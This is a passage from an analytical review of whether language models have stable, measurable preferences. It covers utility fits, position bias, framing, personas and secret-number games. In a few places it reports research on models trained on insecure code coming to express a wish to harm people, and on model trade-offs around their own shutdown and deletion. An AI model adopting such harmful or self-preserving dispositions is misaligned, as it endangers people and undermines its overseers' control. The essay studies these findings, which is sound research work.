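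|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgments with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Disjunction judgments with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Double errors, as a share of conjunction errors | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Average distance from 100%, two outcomes in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average distance from 100%, four outcomes in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |
| Correlation between conjunction and disjunction errors | 0.03 | 0.97 |

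In an early quantum model from 2011, a person judges the more likely event first and then the other. The resulting probability of both events can exceed that of the less likely event but not that of the more likely one, so double errors cannot occur. A 2025 version adds noise, which allows double errors and violations of complementarity. People show both, but GPT-5 rarely shows either, so Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 resembles the early model more closely. They compared patterns without fitting either model to the data, and they acknowledge that the high correlation might be a side effect of GPT-5's low error rates.

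### A classical explanation of GPT-5's errors

A classical explanation fits this pattern at least as well. On average, GPT-5 gave Donald Trump about a 68% chance of winning Ohio and a 91% chance of winning Missouri. If Trump won Ohio, the closer state, he would almost certainly win Missouri too, so a consistent forecaster would put his chance of winning both just below 68%. Suppose GPT-5's estimate for Ohio drifts up between questions, and it later gives him a 70% chance of winning both states. That is above its earlier estimate for Ohio but well below its estimate for Missouri, so it counts as a single conjunction error. Such drift is plausible because GPT-5 answered the single-state questions first and could see only its seven most recent questions and answers.

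If GPT-5 also makes the probabilities of opposite outcomes add up to 100%, it must give Biden a 30% chance of winning Ohio or Missouri. This is below the 32% it gave him for Ohio alone, so it is a disjunction error of the same size as the conjunction error. Every conjunction error would then have a matching disjunction error, which would explain both the nearly identical error rates and the correlation of 0.97. The probabilities of the four possible outcomes in the two states could still add up to 100%.

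The early quantum model has trouble with those four outcomes. In the version of the Linda problem described earlier, she is a bank teller with probability 25% and a feminist with probability 75%. Judging the more likely event first gives these results:

| Description | Probability |
|---|---|
| Feminist and bank teller | 56.25% |
| Feminist, not a bank teller | 18.75% |
| Bank teller, not a feminist | 6.25% |
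| Neither | 56.25% |
| Total | 137.5% |

The excess comes from judging the events in different orders for different descriptions. GPT-5's totals missed 100% by only about 0.1 points on average.

Those totals are also a problem for classical models that add independent random error to each answer, such as the one Imannezhad and colleagues describe but do not fit. The classical explanation therefore needs an estimate that drifts as a whole, and nobody appears to have fitted that version to the data. Researchers could test the quantum account more directly by asking GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about two events in both orders, since the account's explanation of conjunction errors requires an order effect.

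### From meanings and forecasts to preferences

Most of these experiments measure which meaning, pronoun or forecast a model produces, not which outcome it prefers. The business decisions in Luong Tuan's study come closest to choices, but they are mainly judgments about whether an action is allowed and whether the paperwork is complete.

Researchers could run a Bell test on choices between outcomes, but the correction for direct influences would remove the framing effect they wanted to explain. A framing effect is a shift in answer rates, so it counts as a direct influence and adds to Δ. For example, the 62-point gap between gain and loss wording in GPT-4.1 would add 1.24. Any contextuality left after the correction would be an additional effect and would not explain why the wording changed the choice rate.

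Even a model with fixed utilities could choose inconsistently between gambles if different wordings led it to different probability estimates. Imannezhad and colleagues found that GPT-5's estimates were largely consistent with each other, but they did not describe the same event in both gain and loss terms, so their results don't rule this out.

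## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

The best evidence that language models have settled preferences comes from studies that collect thousands of choices and test whether one utility function can account for them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering* that one can, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. They conclude that large models acquire value systems in training, including values their developers did not intend.

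### Fitting one scale to many choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two at a time, labeled A and B, and asked it to answer with the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They also swapped the two outcomes and pooled the answers from both orders into one choice rate per pair.

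Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the software tested only some of them. It concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value and that it had rarely compared. The researchers then fitted a version of Thurstone's random utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own amount of random error σ(x):

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over $10 also 84% of the time. If all three outcomes have the same amount of error, the two steps in utility are equal, and the model should pick the horse over $10 about 98% of the time. A rate of 60% would be hard to fit on one scale. The real test is much harder, because each outcome's two numbers must account for its comparisons with many others, including pairs the researchers left out of the fitting.

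### Coherence in larger models

The study covered 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in models with higher scores on a standard test of knowledge.

In larger models, the fitted utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the weighted average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. The same was true when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire,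 the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Newer models give similar results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case.

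These results are hard to explain if a model's answers depend only on incidental features of each prompt, because a scale fitted to some pairs would then poorly predict the answers to others. They are weaker evidence against indeterminate preferences, because the models answered each comparison independently, so the experiments could not detect whether answering one comparison changes a model's state.

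### When the answer follows the letter

Some answers depend on which option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money:

| Choice | Money listed as A | Car listed as A | Average rate for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or a car | Car | Car | 0% |
| $3,000 or a car | Money | Car | 50% |
| $10,000 or a car | Money | Money | 100% |

With $3,000 on offer, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. Averaged over the two orders, it chose each option 50% of the time, which the fitted model treats as equal utility. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is correct, because "always pick A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to choose. Their main evidence is that averaging over orders improved predictions of held-out choices for many models. They also found that GPT-4o leaned towards A in a range of close comparisons, while Claude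 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards B.

The better predictions show that averaging removes a distortion, but the model may still have a preference when the average is near 50%. Suppose that a preference for the money adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, while listing it first adds 5 and listing it second subtracts 5. The model then picks the money 99.8% of the time when it comes first and 1.8% when it comes second. The average is 50.8%, which looks like indifference, but without the position bias the rate would be 73%. Averaging the log-odds, 6 and −4, recovers the true value of 1. This requires the token probabilities, because ten samples in each order would usually show the money chosen every time when it comes first and never when it comes second.

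*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports a case of such masking. Llama 3.1 70B chose AI-written product descriptions 63% of the time when it had written them itself and 83% of the time when other models had. But it chose by position alone in 72% of the comparisons involving its own texts and 26% of the rest. Among comparisons where it chose the same description in both orders, the difference between its own texts and other models' almost disappeared.

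Researchers can also measure position bias directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) counts preferences as stable only if two labels for the same alternative receive the same probability. If a prompt offers a car as both A and B, any departure from 50% must come from the letter or the position.

Under the indeterminacy theory, GPT-4o has no preference between the money and the car in the $3,000 case until it sees them in a particular order. Each order then produces a definite preference, and the average of 50% describes neither. This is a fair objection to calling the average a preference, but the projection model does not fit the example well. GPT-4o switched from always choosing the money to never choosing it, a gap of 100 points, while the two-dimensional version of the model allows at most 50. Even if the true gap is only 95 points, the model requires at least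 20 ways of seeing a choice between money and a car. A bias towards one letter can be described with a single number, and it also explains why GPT-4o leaned towards A in unrelated comparisons.

A fitted scale can change little even when some individual answers change. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an AI model compared pairs of texts from political science studies. Reversing the order of the texts in each pair changed about 9% of its judgments, but the scores fitted to the judgments from each order correlated at 0.982.

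### Rewording, personas and settings

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels, and put the question after a long passage about software. The utilities remained strongly correlated across all these changes.

One of these tests is called "framing", but it only replaced questions such as "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?" and kept the descriptions of the outcomes the same. It therefore tests prompt sensitivity, not framing effects as defined here. A high correlation can also coexist with many reversals. If two sets of utilities follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.95, about 10% of pairs are in the opposite order, mostly pairs that are close in value.

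Personas make a much larger difference. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A defender of fixed utilities can reply that the model was predicting other people's choices and that its own preferences had not changed. This reply assumes that the model has its own preferences when it is not playing a part. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites work by Naama Rozen and colleagues in which models showed coherent, humanlike values only when the prompt gave them a personality.

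Deployment context can affect a model's choices even without such a role. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' choices between countries across deployment contexts. Changing the context produced a significant shift in 37% of the comparisons tested, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10%. A utility function measured in one context may therefore not apply in another context, even if it holds when the questions are paraphrased.

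Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models gave unstable answers even to ordinary survey questions. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversed the order of the answer scale, and varied whether the models answered with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries in the human data. In another experiment, models compared cover letters written to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

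These findings do not directly contradict the utility fits. A survey answer such as "rather important" depends on how a model uses the scale, a problem that choices between two outcomes avoid. The models also ran at a temperature of 0, which can exaggerate such shifts. But the results are a good reason to doubt any value measured with only one format.

### Allowing "no preference"

The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o valued lives in the 11 countries unequally on a four-point scale that forced it to favor one side, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale offered that option. The researchers conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", meaning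 that the method of asking helps to produce the preference.

Another explanation is that training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, while leaving a slight bias that appears only when it cannot give that answer. Someone who believes in equal treatment may likewise have a bias that shows up in forced choices. The two results are compatible, and neither shows which answer would guide the model's actions. Comparisons of nationalities are also unusual because they have an obviously approved answer. We would learn more about preferences in general by repeating the experiment with options that don't have one, such as a kayak and a horse.

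The arithmetic behind the exchange rate can also make a slight lean look extreme. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N people from a country with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a measures how much the number of people matters and b depends on the country. If a is the same for both countries, ten lives in one are worth one life in the other when their values of b differ by a ln 10. With a = 0.2, for instance, that difference is only 0.46. If the random error for each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, a model with these utilities would choose one Japanese life over one American life just 63% of the time. The less a model's choices depend on the number of lives, the larger the exchange rate that a given lean produces.

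The question of which state of the world is preferable is also incomplete, because neither option specifies what happens to the people in the other. As in the disease problem, a complete description might change the answer.

### One ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea of a single utility function more directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. For each task, the models compared every pair of 50 items in both orders with four prompt wordings.

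Suppose a language model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. A random utility model with the same error for every item then requires it to pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Nearly all the language models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the prompt's wording and order stayed the same. In the car dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

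The version of the random utility model in *Utility Engineering* can break the rule because it gives each outcome its own amount of error, so Chawla and colleagues go too far in saying that no random utility model can explain such violations. For example, let x have a utility of 2 and both y and z a utility of 0, with variances of 0.5 for x and y and 15.5 for z. The model picks x over y 98% of the time and is evenly split between y and z, yet picks x over z only 69% of the time. Neither version can produce a cycle of majority choices, as in the car example, because the option with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

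Their alternative is that a model contains several consistent orderings and draws one for each choice. Suppose a model uses the orderings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y equally often. It then chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time, even though every choice follows a consistent ordering. In many cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering, especially for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The estimated number of orderings in the car dilemmas ranged from one in Gemma 4 31B to nearly five in DeepSeek-R1 14B.

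A model with several orderings may not have several sets of values. In the population task, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. The researchers have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models, and errors correlated across items could produce a similar pattern.

A mixture of this kind is a classical model with a testable prediction, although it resembles indeterminacy because no single ranking applies before the draw. Any one ranking can satisfy at most two of "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", so the three choice rates can total at most 200%. The example above reaches this limit. A higher total would rule out every mixture of rankings, although a classical process that responds to each pair separately could still produce it.

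The cycles may be compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. That study used outcomes as different as receiving a kayak and an asteroid hitting Earth, which are easier to rank consistently than 50 jokes or 50 potential victims.

### From choices to behavior

A utility function that predicts a model's choices well may not predict what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman had their seven models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's utility ranking. A panel of AI judges, who could not see the promised outcome, preferred the work done for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time. The 95% interval, 48.7% to 53.6%, includes 50%, so there was no clear effect.

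Urging the models to make an effort produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better work. Promising to fund something harmful lowered the quality, so they did not simply ignore the sponsor. Still, the result does not show that the fitted preferences are unreal, because a person who prefers one charity to another might write an equally good essay for either.

Choices about tasks may be more closely tied to behavior. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then had to perform them. The models tended to avoid tedious work, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) found that models' stated preferences correlated with their behavior in a virtual environment. The correlation was stronger in some models than others, and changes to the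 set-up altered the responses.

Results are less orderly for trade-offs that involve the models themselves. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) tested eight models on scenarios such as shutdown, deletion and leisure time, with varying stakes. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario type showed what Mikaelson counts as meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. But a model that gives the same answer at every level of stakes may have a preference too strong for the tested range to change, which is another form of saturation.

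### Incomplete preferences

Two options can also lack a ranking. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French forces or stay with his elderly mother. The student prefers neither option, but they are not equally good to him. Philosophers detect such cases with the small-improvement test. If the options were equally good to him, a slight improvement to one would make him prefer it. If he still has no preference when joining the fight would do slightly more good, his preferences are incomplete.

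Incomplete and indeterminate preferences differ in what happens after a choice. In the indeterminacy theory, answering the question creates a definite preference, so the agent gives the same answer if asked again at once. When a preference is incomplete, the options stay unranked however a question presents them. A forced answer is then arbitrary, and the agent may choose differently next time. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that people who have to choose between options they cannot compare may reverse their choice, and will then look irrational to an AI that is trying to learn their utilities. Researchers who force language models to choose could likewise mistake the models' incomplete preferences for irrationality.

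A fitted utility function cannot show that preferences are incomplete, because it gives every option a number and so either ranks any two options or ties them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest representing people's incomplete preferences with ranges of utility. For example, an agent might value a car at anywhere from $2,000 to $5,000, and would then rank it only against sums outside that range. Mazeika and colleagues measure what they call completeness by how decisively a model chooses, but an agent that is exactly indifferent between two options has complete preferences without being decisive at all.

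GPT-4o's choice between a car and $3,000 could reflect either indifference or incompleteness. The other sums tested, $1,000 and $10,000, are too far from $3,000 to count as small improvements. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, exact indifference would be unlikely, but a strong position bias could produce the same answers. Token probabilities could help distinguish position bias from incompleteness. With a position bias, each extra $100 should slightly raise the log-odds of choosing the money, even while the answer stays "A". There is no reason to expect this trend from an agent with no ranking in that range.

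The "No preference" answers about countries are ambiguous for the same reason. GPT-4o may have valued the lives equally, declined to rank them, or followed a rule against comparing nationalities. A choice between 100 lives in one country and 101 in another would distinguish the first explanation from the other two, provided the numbers affect the model's answers.

### What a good fit shows

A utility function can describe a model's average choices well and still fail to predict its answer to a particular wording. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose utilities were robust in *Utility Engineering*, both responded strongly to gain and loss wording in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment. If the *Utility Engineering* method pooled the two wordings, as it pools the two option orders, GPT-4o-mini's rate for the safe option would be 53%, which looks like near-indifference. GPT-4.1's rate would be 69%,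 so a fit that predicted the safe option would count as correct, even though GPT-4.1 chose the gamble in most runs with the loss wording.

A utility function can fit a language model's choices well even when framing effects are large, because the method assigns utilities to descriptions rather than to the events they describe. A language model could rank 500 descriptions transitively and still place "200 people will be saved" above "400 people will die" when both describe the same event. A random utility model would fit these preferences perfectly, even though they would violate invariance.

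Researchers could test whether a language model has a fixed utility function over events by including both descriptions of each event in the same list of outcomes. If it does, the two descriptions should have equal utilities, apart from estimation error. A reliable difference would support utilities that depend on the frame. This would count against a fixed utility function but wouldn't favor indeterminacy, because frame-dependent utilities still fit a classical model with definite preferences under each wording.

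## What changes inside a language model when it answers

Researchers can inspect the numbers inside an open language model. The theory of indeterminate preferences makes no claim about mechanisms, so their findings cannot refute it outright. But if part of the network behaved like a state that an answer projects, that would be a reason to prefer the theory to its classical rivals.

### One answer, step by step

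Suppose a prompt describes the disease problem in terms of deaths and asks for the letter A or B. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer using the earlier text. The last vector determines the score and probability of each possible next token, say 70% for A and 30% for B. These steps involve no randomness, so the same weights and prompt give the same 70% every time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

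The software then draws a token, say "A", which becomes part of the input for the next question, while the weights stay the same. This resembles projection in some ways. Before the draw there are only probabilities, the draw produces one definite answer, and that answer can change later ones. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, described sampling as collapsing a "superposition" of possible tokens, although they used the word for an ordinary probability distribution. The details are different:

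| | Indeterminate preference | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | An arrow whose squared amplitudes are the probabilities | Weights and a text, from which the network computes the probabilities |
| Effect of the answer | The arrow moves onto the line for that answer | The text gets longer |
| Same question again at once | Same answer with certainty | Same answer with whatever probability the network computes |
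| What remains of the earlier state | Nothing, in two dimensions | All the earlier text |
| Starting again | Needs a new agent in the original state | Deleting the answer restores the original probabilities |

When a language model answers, the only change is that its probabilities are now conditioned on one more piece of text. If a researcher typed an identical answer into the transcript, it would have exactly the same effect. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains that although the software caches intermediate results to save work, the tokens and the weights completely determine what the cache contains. Randomness enters only through the tokens that the software draws.

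A model that reasons in writing may treat a game as a test of generosity in some runs and as a test of smartness in others. Its overall cooperation rate is then the weighted average of the rates in the two kinds of run, with no interference term, whether or not anyone reads the reasoning. If the same model cooperates at a different rate when it answers immediately, that is because the text before its answer no longer includes the reasoning.

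In the account of framing as a first question, a person settles at random on one way of seeing the problem before choosing. This is hard to apply to a model that answers with a single letter, because a given wording produces the same vectors in every run, which leaves no random first step. The model can settle on different views of the problem in different runs only if it writes out its reasoning before answering.

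### Word vectors and the word "superposition"

The vector of a word with several meanings seems more like a quantum state. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) uses the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution, the edge of a river or a seat. Older systems such as word2vec give each word a single vector. Under one model of how these vectors arise, the vector for "bank" is roughly an average of the vectors for its meanings, weighted by how often each meaning occurs.

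Svozil argues that this average is not a quantum superposition. Its weights are frequencies, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. The amplitudes in a superposition can be negative or complex, and their squared sizes add up to 1. Unlike frequencies, amplitudes can therefore differ in sign, which can change the probabilities of answers to a later question. For example, amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give two answers probabilities of 36% and 64%, and so do amplitudes of 0.6 and −0.8. But if the "yes" line of a second question lies halfway between the lines for the first two answers, the probability of "yes" is 98% with the first pair of amplitudes and 2% with the second.

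Modern language models also start with one vector per token, but they then compute a different vector for "bank" in "river bank" and in "central bank". The surrounding words determine the new vector. Svozil denies that this change is a collapse, since no rule turns squared amplitudes into a random outcome.

Inside the network, positive and negative contributions to a score can cancel, which looks more like interference. But the final step, which turns scores into probabilities, works differently. Reversing the sign of every amplitude in a quantum state leaves all the probabilities unchanged, whereas reversing the signs of the scores for A and B turns 70% and 30% into 30% and 70%. Svozil also constructs a toy quantum version of attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different parts of a text. His version needs complex amplitudes and a squared readout, and an ordinary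 language model has neither.

This argument rules out one physical-sounding picture of the network, but not the use of quantum formulas to summarize a model's answers.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use "superposition" for something else. A network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others. If two directions have an overlap of 0.1 and the features have strengths of 1 and 2, the first reads as 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. Some people call this error interference too, but both features have definite strengths throughout, whether or not a question is asked.

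Agostino and colleagues propose a quantum theory of meaning in their 2025 paper. Their framework represents an expression as a state vector with complex amplitudes, and the expression has no meaning of its own. A reader's goals, knowledge and current context define a measurement, and interpreting the expression means obtaining one of that measurement's outcomes. Two readers' interpretations need not commute, so their order can matter. They also give an equation, modeled on Schrödinger's, for how the state changes over time, but do not use it in their experiments.

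The framework is hard to test in this form because it does not specify the basic directions of the space in advance or give a method for finding the amplitudes of a particular sentence. The evidence offered for it is a set of Bell scores that chance could explain. Agostino and colleagues also compare attention to a collapse onto one interpretation, a comparison that Svozil's argument undermines. But their state vector belongs to the expression, and they say that its amplitudes have no counterpart in a language model's weights. Even if the framework usefully described how readers interpret text, it would not show that a language model contains such a state.

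### Testing for an answer nobody has asked for

Shanahan and colleagues used the game of twenty questions to illustrate the lack of commitment in language models. A person playing the game thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a language model told to do the same can answer each question consistently with its earlier answers without ever having chosen an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues based this argument on how models generate text and did not report how often the object changed.

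*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) gives an example from a teaching tool for physics students. In a guessing game, Gemini 2.5 Flash had already said that its object was man-made. From that point, the software asked 16 times whether the object was relatively small, and the model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. One game that continued from "yes" ended with a lamp, and another that continued from "no" ended with a car.

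Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models more systematically. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, inserted a reply saying it had done so, and asked whether the number was 1. They asked about each of the other numbers in separate conversations, and ran each question 200 times. If a model picks a number before the question and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1.

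For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they almost always said "no". Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to how unlikely any single guess is to be right. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09, close to the correct value of 1, but this seems to be a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Even a total of 1 would not prove that a model had picked a number, since a model that said "yes" at random 10% of the time would have the same total.

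These totals do not support projection either. Ten mutually exclusive answers correspond to ten perpendicular lines, so the squared amplitudes must also add up to 1. A defender of projection could add an eleventh line for "no number at all", which would allow totals below 1 but not a total of 2.18.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers in different continuations of the same game. Four open models either kept a secret word while a player guessed its letters, or acted as a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret. In the others they asked about five candidates that fit the conversation so far, including the secret named in the first branch. A model passed if it confirmed that secret and rejected the other candidates.

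The models passed 2% to 12% of Hangman games and 2% to 26% of the medical ones when the software discarded their reasoning after each turn. When it kept the reasoning, they passed 82% to 98% of Hangman games, though the medical results ranged from 16% to 82%. Short private notes that the model rewrote every turn worked about as well as keeping the reasoning. A model can therefore have a definite answer before anyone asks, if it has written that answer down where it can read it later. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that some newer interfaces do keep reasoning between turns.

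Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model can keep a fixed secret if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the conversation so far in a word-guessing game fits both "jazz" and "buzz", and the player guesses the letter "a". The correct reply depends on the secret word, but the model's probabilities depend only on the conversation, so they cannot be right for both words.

This argument rules out a secret that could have been either word, but not one that the weights determine. A program that always plays "jazz" has access only to the public conversation, yet it never contradicts itself. GPT-4o came close to such a fixed choice in the number game. At a temperature of 0.1, it said "yes" to 7 in 90% of runs and to 6 in 9%, and almost never to any other number.

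A model's failure to remember a number it was asked to think of is poor evidence that it has no settled preferences. The number is an arbitrary choice that can differ between conversations, so the model has to store it somewhere. The model doesn't have to store a preference for saving more lives in this way, because its weights can produce that preference each time.

### No fixed answer and no interference

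A player who has not chosen a secret number can give answers with exactly the same probabilities as one who chose a number in advance. Suppose we ask a player to think of a number from 1 to 10, then ask whether it is even and whether it is above 7. If the player picked the number at random beforehand, the chance of "even, above 7" is 2 in 10 (8 or 10), and the chance of "odd, above 7" is 1 in 10 (only 9).

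Suppose instead that the player picks no number and answers each question at random, giving each answer with a probability equal to the share of the remaining numbers that fit it. The player says "even" half the time, which leaves 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and then says "above 7" with probability 2/5. The chance of both answers is again 2 in 10. After "odd", the probability of "above 7" is 1/5, so the chance of that pair is again 1 in 10. The total chance of "above 7" is 30%, the same as if we had asked that question directly. The interference term is therefore zero, even though the player never picked a number.

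Kocakir and Ugurdag make the same point about Bulls and Cows, in which a host thinks of a five-digit number and scores each guess by its correct digits. They describe a host that has no number but chooses each score as if it had just picked a number at random from those that fit its earlier scores. Its games have exactly the same distribution as those of a host with a randomly chosen secret number. In 300 simulated games with each host, the guesser needed an average of 5.92 guesses in both cases.

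Real models are much less consistent. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026, and each time it said that it had picked a number. By the fourth to seventh turn of each game, no number fit all its answers. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685 possible, but when the player guessed it, ChatGPT said that only two digits were correct. These contradictions show that ChatGPT was not scoring the guesses correctly against a fixed number. A classical program that sometimes ignores its earlier answers makes the same kind of mistake, so the contradictions are not interference.

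Contradictions do not always show that a model failed to settle on a hidden object. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object and compare it with others by size, weight and similar properties. In 13.5% of games, it answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself. When they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, so that the model had nothing to remember, the rate rose only to 27.5%.

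### Characters that a wording might select

Another view is that a language model contains many characters and the text selects among them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate people and fictional characters by training on large collections of text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mainly talk to.

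Some of the evidence comes from side effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code can start to express a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. On this view, secret flaws in the code are evidence of a malicious author, but requesting the flaws makes them evidence of an obedient one. Other evidence comes from the network's internal activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions associated with character traits form early in training and can still steer the finished model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) cites work in which directions for emotions, extracted from stories about people, shifted the Assistant's preferences.

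This could explain framing if gain and loss wordings bring out different characters. Suppose a model can answer as a cautious official, who takes the certain option 90% of the time, or as a gambler, who takes it 10% of the time. If the gain wording brings out the official with probability 80%, the model takes the certain option 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. If the loss wording brings out the official with probability only 20%, the model takes it 26% of the time. The model is then a classical mixture of the two characters, in proportions that depend on the wording. Each character has stable utilities, but no single utility function describes the model under both wordings.

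If an answer only reveals which character is speaking, the characters are fixed types, which cannot produce order effects. Explaining the order effects that Kang measured requires the further assumption that the first question or its answer changes which character is speaking, or how that character answers.

A simpler possibility is that the same character responds to both wordings. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by consistent values and allows its behavior to vary with the situation. The Assistant could have learned from human text to avoid risks when outcomes are framed as gains and take them when outcomes are framed as losses, as prospect theory describes. Researchers could test this by giving a model an explicit character and measuring the framing gap again, which should shrink if it came from switching between characters.

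Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They leave open whether the network has goals of its own beyond those of the characters it simulates.

### Where a frame changes the scores

Hwang and colleagues looked inside three open models to see how rewriting a moral, medical or legal case changed the models' choices. They used the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. This let them track the difference between the two options' scores from layer to layer.

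In all three models, cases where the frame changed the decision separated from the others mainly in the middle and final layers. Some separation at the end is inevitable because the researchers sorted the cases by the final decision. The small separation in early layers is more informative, although the logit lens can miss information that those layers store in another form.

The lens also showed which words each frame made more likely inside the network. In Mistral, these included "immediate" and "instantly" when the frame stressed short-term or long-term consequences. In Llama, they included "tie" and "tied" when the wording was vivid, though vivid wording had changed few decisions. Value-laden wording changed the most decisions but produced no clear pattern of words, so its mechanism remains unclear.

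Hwang and colleagues then tried to block the effect by telling the models to step back from the presentation and rely on their core values. They also edited an internal vector, adding a direction associated with those values and removing four directions along which changes in time horizon and vividness had moved the vector. Together, these interventions reduced the share of altered decisions from 29% to 13% in Llama, from 32% to 21% in Qwen and from 22% to 18% in Mistral.

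In tests on Llama, wording about short-term and long-term consequences altered 30% of decisions with no treatment and 13% with the full method. It altered 46% when the four directions were not removed and 39% when the instruction was left out, so omitting either part made the model less stable than no treatment did. For value-laden wording, removing the four directions made almost no difference, but leaving out the added value direction raised the share of altered decisions from 13% to 29%.

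These interventions are better evidence about causes than the logit lens alone, because researchers change the network and observe how the choice changes. The results suggest that different frames act through at least partly different internal directions and shift the scores before the software draws an answer. Hwang and colleagues did not include gain and loss wordings of the same outcome. Repeating the experiment with "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" would show whether the classic framing effect works the same way.
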